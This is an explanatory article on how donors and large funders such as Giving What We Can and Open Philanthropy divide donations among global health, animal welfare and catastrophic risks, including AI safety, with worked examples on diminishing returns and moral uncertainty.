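# Splitting donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including AI

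## How Giving What We Can lets donors choose between causes

Effective giving means choosing where to donate by asking how much good each extra dollar will do. Trials and cost data can show whether one malaria charity prevents more deaths per dollar than another, but they are much less help in choosing between malaria nets, better conditions for farmed hens, and research into keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Many donors who face that choice divide their money among the causes.

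Giving What We Can (GWWC) offers a simple way to split donations between causes. The moral philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill co-founded it in 2009. It recommends charities, runs a donation platform and asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income. By August 2026, 12,763 people had taken a giving pledge, according to GWWC's *Donation platform*. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record more than $80 million in gifts with GWWC each year.

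GWWC recommends three cause areas. Global health and wellbeing covers poverty and preventable disease, mostly in low-income countries. Animal welfare mainly concerns farmed animals, and an estimated 31 billion farmed land animals are alive at any one time. The third area is reducing global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI that people cannot control.

A donor's preference among these depends on what GWWC calls a worldview, meaning the donor's values and starting assumptions. Some of these beliefs are moral, such as how much a hen's suffering counts compared with a person's. Others are about facts, such as how likely an engineered pandemic is, or about method, such as how far to trust an estimate that no trial can check. Thoughtful people disagree about all of them. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about the moral beliefs, and it can remain even when people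 agree on all the facts. An important worldview here is longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future deserve very great weight in present decisions. Because far more people may live in the future than are alive now, longtermists tend to prioritise preventing catastrophes.

Donors with different worldviews can support the same cause area, and they don't have to be longtermists to fund work on catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can points out that some donors fund this work to protect future generations, while others think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely and preventable enough to make this work the best way to help people already alive.

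Giving What We Can bases its case for the three areas on scale (how many lives a problem affects), neglectedness (how little money it gets relative to its size) and tractability (how much extra work would help). According to its *Cause areas*, no area ranks first on all three criteria. Global health is the smallest in scale but probably the most tractable, because proven treatments exist. Animal welfare is much larger and much more neglected. About 95% of US donations for animals go to organisations for companion animals, such as shelters, although farmed animals make up nearly all the non-wild animals that people kill. Catastrophic risk is by far the largest in scale, since a disaster could cut off the whole human future, but it is also the hardest to make progress on.

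This does not yet show that the causes are on a par. As people usually define the three factors, they multiply together into cost-effectiveness:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}}\times\frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}\times\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The fractions on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. A cause can rank last on one factor and still have the highest product by a wide margin, so ranking causes on each factor separately does not determine the overall ranking. GWWC does not fill in the numbers because its staff think the measure of "good done" depends heavily on values. They do not expect to publish a ranking across causes unless they change their minds about that. The research team compares options within a cause and leaves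 the choice between causes to the donor.

A comparison GWWC gives donors illustrates the difficulty. A donation of $5,000 to corporate campaigns for cage-free eggs could improve the lives of at least 50,000 chickens. This figure is based on an estimate by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge that each dollar significantly improves conditions for between 10 and 160 chickens. GWWC used the bottom of the range because the estimates are a few years old and early campaigns were unusually cheap. The same $5,000 would pay for about a week of research into a catastrophic risk problem like AI alignment or nuclear security. Or it could buy 1,000 malaria nets at the $5 each that GWWC quotes.

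These results have no common unit, and converting between them raises different kinds of problems. To compare hens with nets, a donor needs a view on the moral weight of a hen, which is largely a question of values. The week of research is even harder to value because it is something the money buys, not yet a benefit to anyone. GWWC acknowledges that the week might produce a breakthrough or nothing at all, so even a donor with settled values would not know what it is worth.

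Many people in GWWC's community have reported that indecision about where to give at first stopped them from giving at all, and GWWC recommends that anyone in that position simply split their gift. This is sensible advice for getting people to give, though the evidence for it is anecdotal. It is a reason to split rather than give nothing, but a donor could also overcome indecision by tossing a coin and giving everything to the winner. Preferring a split to a single cause chosen at random needs a separate argument. Open Philanthropy made the best-known one in 2016, for very large funders.

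### Evaluators, funds and the bundle

A donor who splits donations through GWWC chooses the share for each cause and delegates the rest. The United States alone has more than a million charities, too many for one research team to assess, so GWWC studies the organisations that evaluate charities or make grants, and decides which of them to rely on. It calls this "evaluating evaluators". In 2023 it looked at six of these organisations, two in each cause area. The researchers began with a general list of questions and a request for information, then identified the few questions that would determine whether to rely on the evaluator. They sent these to the evaluator for comment and kept investigating until they felt able to defend a decision.

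The checks were fairly light. Giving What We Can reports spending an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence, and acknowledges that its team generally had little specialist knowledge of the fields. It also warns that its recommendations can be no better than the available evaluators, and it has less confidence in those for animals than in those for global health. Conflicts of interest came up in many cases. Still, nobody had independently evaluated these evaluators before, and the realistic alternative for most donors was to rely on reputation, which is roughly what Giving What We Can itself did until 2023.

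Donors can also give to a pooled fund for each cause. GWWC passes the donations on every quarter, usually to funds run by evaluators it has approved. The managers of those funds then pick the projects. If GWWC changes its mind about an evaluator, it redirects the money without the donor having to do anything.

The All Causes Bundle is a single donation that Giving What We Can (GWWC) divides among the three funds. Donors can choose an equal split or any other allocation, such as half to one fund and a quarter to each of the others. GWWC was still offering the bundle in August 2026. The shares stay fixed until the donor changes them, which is the main difference from the Cross-Cause Fund of the research group Rethink Priorities, whose managers decide how much each cause gets. Donors can also skip the pooled funds and build their own mix of individual funds and charities.

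GWWC's own employees show how differently people with the same information can choose to give. In December 2025, several of them described their giving for the year in a post by Giving What We Can (2025). Aidan Whitfield expected most of his money to go to two animal welfare funds. Casey Yates gave roughly 70% to global health, 20% to animals and 5% to catastrophic risks. James Rayton deliberately spread his gifts because he had no settled view about which cause carries the greatest moral weight, "so I hedge". He divided them unevenly, with 40% going to a fund run by the global health evaluator GiveWell, 10% each to an animal welfare fund and GWWC's catastrophic-risk fund, and the rest in portions of about 10%.

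### How donors have divided their money

*GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* estimates that pledgers gave $26 million in those three years because of Giving What We Can (GWWC). The research team also sorted all the donations it had on record by cause, whether or not GWWC had prompted them.

| Cause area | Share of pledge donations, 2020–2022 | Share of other donations, 2020–2022 |
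|---|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | 65% | 43% |
| Creating a better future | 11% | 15% |
| Animal welfare | 7% | 13% |
| More than one cause, or unknown | 17% | 29% |

Human wellbeing has the largest share, and that share is even larger among people who had taken a pledge. "Creating a better future" only roughly matches today's catastrophic-risk area, since it could include climate work as well as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

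The percentages cover only charities and funds for which the team had recorded more than $500,000 over the three years, so they probably understate causes whose money goes to many small organisations. Large gifts can also change the totals substantially. A later $10 million donation to a climate fund exceeded everything recorded under "creating a better future" for the whole period. The table also cannot show how common splitting is, because it gives only each cause's share of the money. The same percentages could come from donors who all split their money 65 to 7 to 11 or from donors who each gave to a single cause.

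The records also don't capture everyone. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that only about 30% of people who take the 10% pledge are still recording donations on the platform five years later. Some of the others may be giving without reporting it, but surveys found no meaningful evidence that most of them are. That report has a chapter on donations by cause area, and the 2025 evaluation includes a public sheet classifying pledge gifts by cause. Both are good starting points for finding more recent shares.

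GWWC's neutrality between causes also affects how it measures its own success. It estimates that each dollar it spent in 2025 caused $7 in donations to highly effective charities. For this calculation, it classes recipients as either effective or not effective (or unknown), and counts a dollar to any effective charity the same. In the discussion below *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026), Whitfield concedes that the multiplier is lower than it appears for a person with any particular worldview. For example, someone who thinks only the animal charities do much good should count only the part of the $7 that goes to them.

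### The catastrophic-risk fund in 2026

This arrangement depends on having evaluators to delegate to, and there are almost no evaluators left for catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can created its Risks and Resilience Fund for this area in November 2023. From the start, the fund gave half its money to the Long-Term Future Fund, run by the grantmaker EA Funds, and half to the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors. Giving What We Can split the money evenly because its 2023 evaluation found no clear, justifiable reason why a donor's extra dollar would do more good in one than in the other.

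GWWC had ties to both recipients. It helped create the Emerging Challenges Fund and wrote its grant reports until November 2023, when it gave up that role so that it could judge the fund more impartially, according to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. EA Funds was at that time part of the same parent organisation as GWWC, and staff acknowledged the conflict of interest when they launched the new funds. The two recipients together received only about $137,000, £76,000 and €17,000 in the June and July 2026 grants listed in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*.

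Both are now closing. Longview Philanthropy explains in its *Emerging Challenges Fund* notice that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, while its strength is advising major donors. More than 2,000 people had contributed to the fund since August 2022, and it had granted over $3.5 million. Longview now refers its small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which used to send half its money to Longview.

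The Long-Term Future Fund was older and larger, with more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its managers decided to step back. One of them, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, mentions better uses of their time and the legal difficulty of making unusual grants inside a larger charity, and adds that several other funders now run big AI safety programmes, unlike in 2017. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance will go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and another $0.9 million or so will seed a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund.

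GWWC decided that its old evaluation did not apply to a fund with a new team and a different scope. It approached eight potential evaluators about a review in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risks or pandemics, although several grantmakers work on them.

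Under *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can (GWWC) sends donations that arrived before October 2026 to the final grant rounds of the two closing funds. If the nuclear fund passes its evaluation, GWWC will probably send it a share of later donations, but it does not expect to send everything there, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk. The rest will wait for a wider set of evaluations in early 2027, with normal quarterly grants resuming from the second quarter. If those evaluations don't find anyone it can rely on, GWWC expects to choose grants itself with help from outside experts. It aimed to have the nuclear result ready by December 2026, and in early November the fund's page still listed that evaluation as under way.

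The change is substantial for donors who chose this bucket because of AI. In recent years the Long-Term Future Fund had come to fund mostly work on AI risk, and the Emerging Challenges Fund supported such work too. If someone gives $3,000 through the bundle in December 2026, split equally, the $2,000 for health and animals will be passed on as before. Of the remaining $1,000, some may go to nuclear weapons policy and the rest will stay in the fund. Under GWWC's current plan, none of that $1,000 will reach an AI project before the 2027 evaluations are finished.

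Donors can instead give the AI share directly to the Transformative AI Fund. GWWC has not yet evaluated this fund, so its platform lists it without recommending it. EA Funds says the fund provides early funding for technical AI safety and AI governance, with grants typically below $150,000, and supports pandemic and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. The platform also lists Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which GWWC has not yet evaluated or recommended either.

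How much the delay matters depends on how urgent small AI grants are. EA Funds expects people who have grown rich through AI to give a great deal of money, and cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether there are enough organisations to use it. If so, a six-month wait matters a lot. But the people making this case are raising money for that purpose, and the outgoing managers' remark about all the new funders suggests that fewer good projects now depend on small donors. GWWC prefers to wait until it knows more. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when the new fund should have made some grants to assess, and has promised a first public report on its grantmaking before the end of 2026.

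## Why Open Philanthropy divided its money into buckets

Open Philanthropy began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became a separate grantmaker. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By 2016 it was using the same fortune to fund malaria nets, campaigns to free hens from cages, and research on AI risk. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended this in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used the term to mean putting significant resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares.

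Karnofsky concedes that with perfect information, one worldview would probably be a far better guide to giving than the rest. His rough figures for hens and malaria nets differ by a factor of 10,000 if a hen's year counts as much as a person's. He also rejects the investor's reason for diversifying, which is to avoid ruin. A foundation whose grants all fail suffers no special penalty, so it can accept a high chance of achieving nothing in return for a chance of doing a great deal of good. But he argues that even a funder who cares only about expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed) should often diversify.

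This argument for splitting the money holds only if several worldviews are highly plausible and returns to each of them diminish strongly. Karnofsky calls worldviews "highly plausible" if he could imagine settling on any one of them, after thinking harder, as the best basis for giving. He tends to regard them as "in the same ballpark of expected value". This is a stronger condition than accepting that one's favourite view might be wrong. Some longtermists accept a 99% chance that their arguments are misguided and still want to put everything into the far future, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky finds his kind of doubt hard to model. It rests partly on the fact that intelligent people who know the arguments for each worldview still reject it.

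He guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year over a decade could fund the best opportunities in a field like farm animal welfare or AI risk, help the field grow and draw in other donors. Beyond that, ten times the money might do only twice the good. He made an exception for giving such as cash transfers to poor households, which lose little of their value as the budget grows.

### Ten worldviews and one budget

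Suppose a funder is choosing between ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and that spending ten times as much on a worldview does only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does X good under one of the other nine, it does 5X under the best one. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview therefore does 10X. Splitting the budget equally does 5X through the best worldview and 9X through the others, or 14X in total. The equal split does 40% more good, even though nine-tenths of the money goes to worldviews that look much worse.

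Karnofsky compares only these two allocations, and neither is the best available. The calculation that follows extends his example and does not appear in his essay. Assume that ten times the money does twice the good at every level of funding. The good done is then proportional to $m^{\alpha}$, where $m$ is the money spent and $\alpha=\log_{10}2\approx0.30$. The funder does the most good when the last dollar achieves the same amount everywhere. If the best worldview gets $m_1$ and each of the others gets $m_2$, this means

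$$5\,m_1^{\alpha-1}=m_2^{\alpha-1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{m_1}{m_2}=5^{1/(1-\alpha)}=10$$

The best worldview should get 10/19 of the budget, or about 53%, which is ten times as much as each of the others. The total is about 15.7X. So by Karnofsky's numbers, a funder should diversify, but very unequally.

This answer depends on the assumption that the best worldview is only five times as good as the others. Once it is more than nine times as good, giving it everything beats equal shares. If it is 100 times as good, giving it everything yields 200X, while equal shares yield only 109X. The ideal split would then give it about 99% of the money and do less than 1% more good than giving it everything. Karnofsky accepts that if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better, this probably outweighs diminishing returns.

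Karnofsky does not show that the real gaps between worldviews are small, and some of his concessions suggest they are large. If a worldview has a 10% chance of being 10,000 times better than the rest, its expected value is about 1,000 times theirs. To reduce that to a factor like five, a funder has to distrust this kind of multiplication when the inputs are guesses. Karnofsky does distrust it, so readers who trust it more will find this part of his case much weaker.

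Karnofsky also thinks that mistakes in the estimates strengthen the case for splitting. He imagines that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, and nobody knows which. A funder who gives equal shares to all ten is certain to get at least 1,000X. A funder who backs only one has a one-in-ten chance of picking the valuable worldview and getting 2,000X, which adds only 200X on average. The advantage of splitting again comes from diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, the correct pick would yield 10,000X and the two strategies would come out about even, so uncertainty alone gives a funder who cares only about expected value no reason to split.

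### People with different values

The arguments so far treat worldviews as different estimates of a single quantity, the amount of good done. Karnofsky doubts that this always makes sense, because some disagreements, such as how much animals matter, may be moral ones that no evidence would settle. He therefore adds an argument that doesn't require a common measure of good.

Karnofsky imagines people with different values negotiating over how to use money before any of them knows how much they will have. This is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what principles people would choose for society if they did not know their own place in it. Karnofsky suggests they would agree that anyone who ends up vastly richer than the others should put some money into each person's most important cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. Under his rule that ten times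 the money does twice the good, this makes the rich person only 50% worse off by their own standards. Everyone else does far better than if the rich person funded a single favourite cause.

Suppose there are ten such people and chance makes one of them rich. Without the agreement, each person has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the whole fortune go to their cause. With it, each cause is certain to get a tenth of the fortune, which in this example does half as much good as the whole. Each person can therefore expect five times as much good by their own standards, and can see that the deal is worth taking without comparing the welfare of hens with that of people.

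Nobody made this agreement, though, and a funder may doubt that a hypothetical one creates a real duty. The outcome also depends on which values are included. Karnofsky includes only those he feels torn between. If he included everyone's values, some of the money would go to opera houses and religious missions.

Diversifying also has practical benefits, at least for an organisation with staff. It takes years to hire specialists, learn a field and help the groups in it grow. Karnofsky had recently changed his mind on three issues that strongly affected his ranking of causes, and he expected Open Philanthropy's views to keep changing. If it already had people working in several fields, it could expand quickly in whichever one came to look best, a benefit he calls option value. Those people could also advise donors with other priorities. A funder that backs ten long shots can reasonably hope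 that at least one will succeed, but if it backs only one, it may never learn whether its judgement is any good. Much of this applies only to large funders, and Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

### The 2018 buckets and the problem of a common unit

The 2016 essay left open how much each worldview should get. In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published an update that proposed dividing its capital into buckets, with staff judging the grants in each bucket by the standards of one worldview. It focused on three:

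- On the longtermist view, the best grants are those that most improve the odds of good long-term outcomes for civilisation.
- On the near-termist, human-centric view, what matters is helping people within roughly the next 50 years, and animals count for nothing.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive view has a similar time horizon, but most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help count for at least 1% as much as a human.

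Open Philanthropy divided its money into buckets because it expected that scoring every grant on one scale and funding the best would put nearly all the money behind a single worldview. It also doubted that there was a neutral scale to use. For example, someone who gives 50% credence to each of the two near-termist views could do the sums in human lives or in hen lives. The billion in this table is only an illustration, because Open Philanthropy described the value of a human in hens, on the human-centric view, only as "an astronomical number".

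| Unit | Animal-inclusive view | Human-centric view | Average at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives | A hen counts as 0.01 | A hen counts as 0 | A hen counts as 0.005 |
| Hen lives | A human counts as 100 | A human counts as 1 billion | A human counts as about 500 million |

With the same credences, one person is worth 200 hens in human units and about 500 million hens in hen units. Suppose cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 hen-years per dollar and a health charity improves one human year for $500. The campaigns then look 2,500 times better in human units, but the charity looks about 1,000 times better in hen units.

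The results differ because each calculation holds a different value fixed. In the calculation using human lives, a person has the same value on both views and only the value of a hen is in doubt. In the calculation using hen lives, the reverse is true. Open Philanthropy found human units more intuitive, because there seems to be more at stake in total if animals count, but it knew of no clear principle for choosing between the units. The problem arises only when the disagreement is about values or method. If the only question were whether hens are conscious, Open Philanthropy thought ordinary averaging would be appropriate.

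Some people leave animals out because they distrust numerical guesses at moral weight, especially when those guesses lead to radical conclusions. Averaging turns that distrust into one more number in the kind of calculation they object to. The same goes for people who doubt longtermism because they distrust speculation about the far future.

Open Philanthropy also appealed to a principle about "outlier opportunities". Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between cage-free work and health charities. At the costs given above, and with a hen-year valued at 0.5% of a human year, each dollar of cage-free work is worth 5 human years. Someone then finds a neglected treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. At 2 human years per dollar, this is 1,000 times better than the usual health grant but only 40% as good as cage-free work. If the funder compares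 all grants on a single scale, it should turn the treatment down, and should keep turning down such offers for as long as cage-free work can absorb the money.

Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment anyway, since it would cost just 1% of the budget and do an extraordinary amount of good for people. But if the figure of 5 human years per dollar were known to be right, refusing would be the better choice. The example is persuasive to many readers largely because nobody is that sure of the 0.5%. This uncertainty is a reason not to make the whole budget depend on one number. A human-centric bucket prevents that because its money can pay for the treatment whatever a hen is worth.

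### Setting the shares

The simplest version gives each bucket the same amount, which Open Philanthropy called "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty". It saw several reasons to divide the money unequally. A more credible worldview should get more, perhaps a share equal to the funder's credence in it. A worldview with more at stake should also get more. For example, if a funder has 80% credence in one view and 20% in another, but the second would offer opportunities 1,000 times as good if it were correct, there is a case for giving the second more than 20% of the money.

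Staff can also imagine each bucket as a person with separate goals who can make deals with the others. For example, longtermists and near-termists might agree to enlarge the longtermist bucket if the risk of civilisation collapsing this century turns out to be above one level, and to shrink it if the risk is below another. Open Philanthropy was willing to honour bargains that the two sides would have struck before anyone had studied the risks. This favoured the longtermists, because Open Philanthropy judged that opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks, particularly from AI, were unusually strong and neglected.

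None of this yields a precise number. Staff planned to write down their own preferred allocations and discuss the differences, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. Tentatively, longtermist buckets would get at least 50% of all capital. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year, mainly for practical reasons such as attracting good staff and advisers. Farm animal welfare would keep a substantial budget of no fixed size.

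About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need based on plain estimates, without speculative claims. In practice this meant GiveWell's recommendations, which received $75 million for 2017. The bucket did not follow from any of the three worldviews. Open Philanthropy's board members agreed that it seemed important but disagreed about why. One explanation was that people reasonably trust a funder more if it makes costly gifts whose purpose is obvious. The 10% was a judgement call within a wide range, since a share under 1% seemed clearly too small and one over 50% clearly too large.

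Open Philanthropy also gave up its single benchmark for grants. Staff would instead compare each grant with the last dollar spent from the same bucket. This made budgeting much easier, but it meant that the same outcome could have different values in different buckets.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money now

Open Philanthropy later grouped its programmes into two portfolios: global health and wellbeing, which included farm animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* describes both. After the available assets fell by about a third from their level at the end of 2021, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the organisation's leaders, explained in 2023 that health and wellbeing would get less than they had expected, partly because opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks were growing. Support for GiveWell's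 recommendations dropped from $350 million in 2022 to about $100 million a year.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can support (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors can choose a single fund, and Coefficient Giving accepts that the overall split may therefore differ from the one it would consider ideal.

Coefficient Giving still practises worldview diversification, but with different categories and emphasis. Its *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Science was a practical add-on in 2018 and is now a worldview. The main argument is now that moral views often have no shared scale, a philosophical position that Coefficient Giving calls controversial. Karnofsky's calculation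 about diminishing returns has become a supporting argument. Coefficient Giving generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. It also thinks that smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area. This advice must rest on diminishing returns, because any lack of a common scale for comparing hens and people would affect small donors too.

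The amounts have grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of over $1 billion for 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The AI and biosecurity figures below come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
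| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion committed |

The table leaves out the budgets of some funds, including farm animal welfare, which is also growing significantly, so we can't tell from it whether catastrophic risks still get at least half. It does suggest that the point of steeply diminishing returns has risen since 2016, when Karnofsky placed it at tens of millions of dollars a year for a field like AI risk. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August 2026 alone and was still finding grants it was excited about. As a field grows, it can absorb more money, so the ideal split changes.

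In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's share to be a little over 10% of its 2026 giving and recalled the old idea of straightforward charity. Seven months later it raised the commitment to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving expected much more philanthropic money in future, so it lowered its standard for health grants to one year of healthy life saved per $100, or something equally valuable. It also wanted the last dollar given through GiveWell to do about as much good as the last dollar of its other health grants. These reasons had little to do with the credibility of worldviews.

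Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving compares grants on roughly a single scale, an approach it rejects for comparisons between worldviews. The scale is imprecise. In 2025, its researchers and GiveWell's estimated the value of the same Coefficient Giving grants, and their results differed by a factor of about three. Its leaders also disagree about whether diversification should play any part in these decisions. Chief executive Alexander Berger sees the relatively safe GiveWell grants as a modest extra form of worldview diversification alongside riskier bets on policy and research. Otis Reid, who leads the health work, thinks the estimates of returns already capture the benefits.

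On 30 November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced funding that brings the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, with $2 billion of the new money for malaria. Grants are well behind commitments, with about $373 million paid out on GiveWell's recommendations so far in 2026. Reid attributes the overall increase in giving mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster. Another reason is the expected wave of new donors, though Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that this money depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive.

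## The case for giving everything to one cause

Karnofsky excluded people who give $100,000 a year or less from his advice to diversify. That group includes most of GWWC's donors, who record donations averaging about $4,000 a year each. He also excluded anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

Diminishing returns give very large funders a reason to split their donations, but they barely affect a small gift. Suppose two causes each receive $20 million a year, and the next dollar does 10% more good in the first than in the second. Suppose also that ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed. This table shows how much of that 10% advantage remains after a donor has given to the first cause.

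| Gift to the first cause | Increase in its budget | Lead of its next dollar over the second cause |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005% | 9.996% |
| $100,000 | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| $2.9 million | 15% | None |

Someone with $1,000 should therefore give all of it to the first cause. An equal split would do about 4.5% less good. Only a donor with more than $2.9 million has a reason to give anything to the second. A small project can run out of useful ways to spend money much sooner, but the donor can then move on to the next-best project in the same cause, or let a pooled fund do so.

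The veil-of-ignorance argument also fails for small gifts. Karnofsky's imagined agreement was attractive because a tenth of a fortune did half as much good as the whole, but a tenth of a $1,000 gift does only a tenth as much good. Each of ten people would therefore expect the same good from a guaranteed tenth of the gift as from a one-in-ten chance of directing all of it, so they would have no reason to make the deal. Option value matters little too, because a donor with no staff can easily switch causes next year.

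A donor also doesn't need several causes to avoid staking everything on one project that fails. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors and runs a global health fund, points out in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) that someone who makes five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big success, has an 82% chance of getting none. He suggests that donors who can't vet many projects give to funds that make dozens of grants. A small donor can spread risk this way with one gift to a fund that supports a single cause.

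### How a small credence can decide the matter

So far the best cause has been only 10% better than the alternative. People who favour concentrating their giving often think the real gaps are enormous, and Karnofsky's own figures from 2016 show why. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at $0.01 each. If a hen-year counts as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar.

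If a human year counts for 100 times as much as a hen-year, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good. The two causes are equally good only if the donor values a human year at about 10,000 hen-years. Uncertainty about how much hens count does little to justify splitting either. A donor who is 99% sure that hens count for nothing, but sees a 1% chance that they count as much as people, still finds the campaigns 100 times better in expectation.

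The figures are now old. If we use GWWC's cautious estimate of ten chickens per dollar instead of 200 and change nothing else, the ratio falls to 500, and a 1% credence makes the campaigns only five times better. That would still be enough to decide where a small gift should go. But the result also depends on holding the value of a human year fixed. Open Philanthropy found that fixing the value of a hen-year instead can reverse it. Karnofsky also thought that properly allowing for error in such rough estimates would narrow the gap, though he didn't know by how much.

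The longtermist argument for reducing catastrophic risks, including those from AI, works the same way, with future people in place of hens. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine a donor who could spend $1,000 on preventing human extinction, with perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. At $100 per year of life, the same money spent on malaria nets would give people ten more years. To match that, the future would have to contain $10^{25}$ years of human life. Eight billion people would take more than a quadrillion years to live that many, far longer than the Earth will stay habitable, so at these odds the case for her gift depends on people settling space or becoming vastly more numerous. But if her chance is one in a trillion, a population of today's size would need to survive for only about 1,250 more years.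 Nobody can measure which chance is closer to the truth for $1,000 of AI safety research.

Karnofsky distrusts such calculations here too, and he still treats the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. He adds that people who would prioritize the far future almost regardless of the odds seem to leave themselves no realistic way of changing their minds.

Even if he is right, a small donor should still give everything to whichever cause looks best, though the amount of good lost by splitting would change. If the best of three causes is 10% better than the other two, dividing a gift equally does about 6% less good than concentrating it. That is a small loss for someone who would otherwise be too undecided to give at all, as GWWC found many people were. If the best cause is 100 times better, an equal split loses two-thirds of the good.

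### Whether donors should play safe with other people's welfare

Some donors divide their money because they don't want to risk achieving nothing. Greaves and colleagues describe one called Mustafa, who is choosing between malaria nets and deworming and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. By splitting his $1,000, he might cut the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to 25%. But because he thinks nets are slightly better, splitting also slightly reduces the amount of good he can expect to do.

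Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that this kind of caution is acceptable with our own welfare, but that we should maximise expected welfare when acting for others. He thinks the most persuasive reasons for supporting several charities apply to large grantmakers, not to typical donors.

A simple example supports him. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people and a 40% chance of helping neither, or help one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. The second option guarantees that the gift achieves something. But each person has a 60% chance of being helped under the first option and only a 50% chance under the second, so both would want the donor to choose the first.

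Greaves and colleagues describe an example where a cautious donor picks a plainly worse charity. In it, a coin toss affects how good the world will be, whether or not the donor gives. The numbers here come from setting the example's one variable to 2.

| Goodness of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No gift | 10 | 0 |
| Gift to charity A | 20 | 10 |
| Gift to charity B | 10 | 22 |

Suppose the world's total goodness before any donation is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Charity A adds 10 either way, while Charity B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails. Giving to A therefore leaves the total at 20 on heads or 10 on tails, and giving to B leaves it at 10 or 22. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and only B can exceed 20. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may still prefer A.

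The same caution can lead to worse results when several donors share it. Suppose two donors can each either save two lives for certain, with a small harmful side effect, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. Their gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Together they will save four lives whether they both play safe or both gamble, but if they play safe they will also cause the side effect twice. GWWC's donors are in a somewhat similar position, because many of their failures and successes will offset one another.

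These examples discredit one motive for splitting, but they don't show that every split is a mistake. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that caution about one's own impact can't be purely benevolent. They leave open whether a donor might reasonably be cautious for other reasons, such as wanting to lead a meaningful life.

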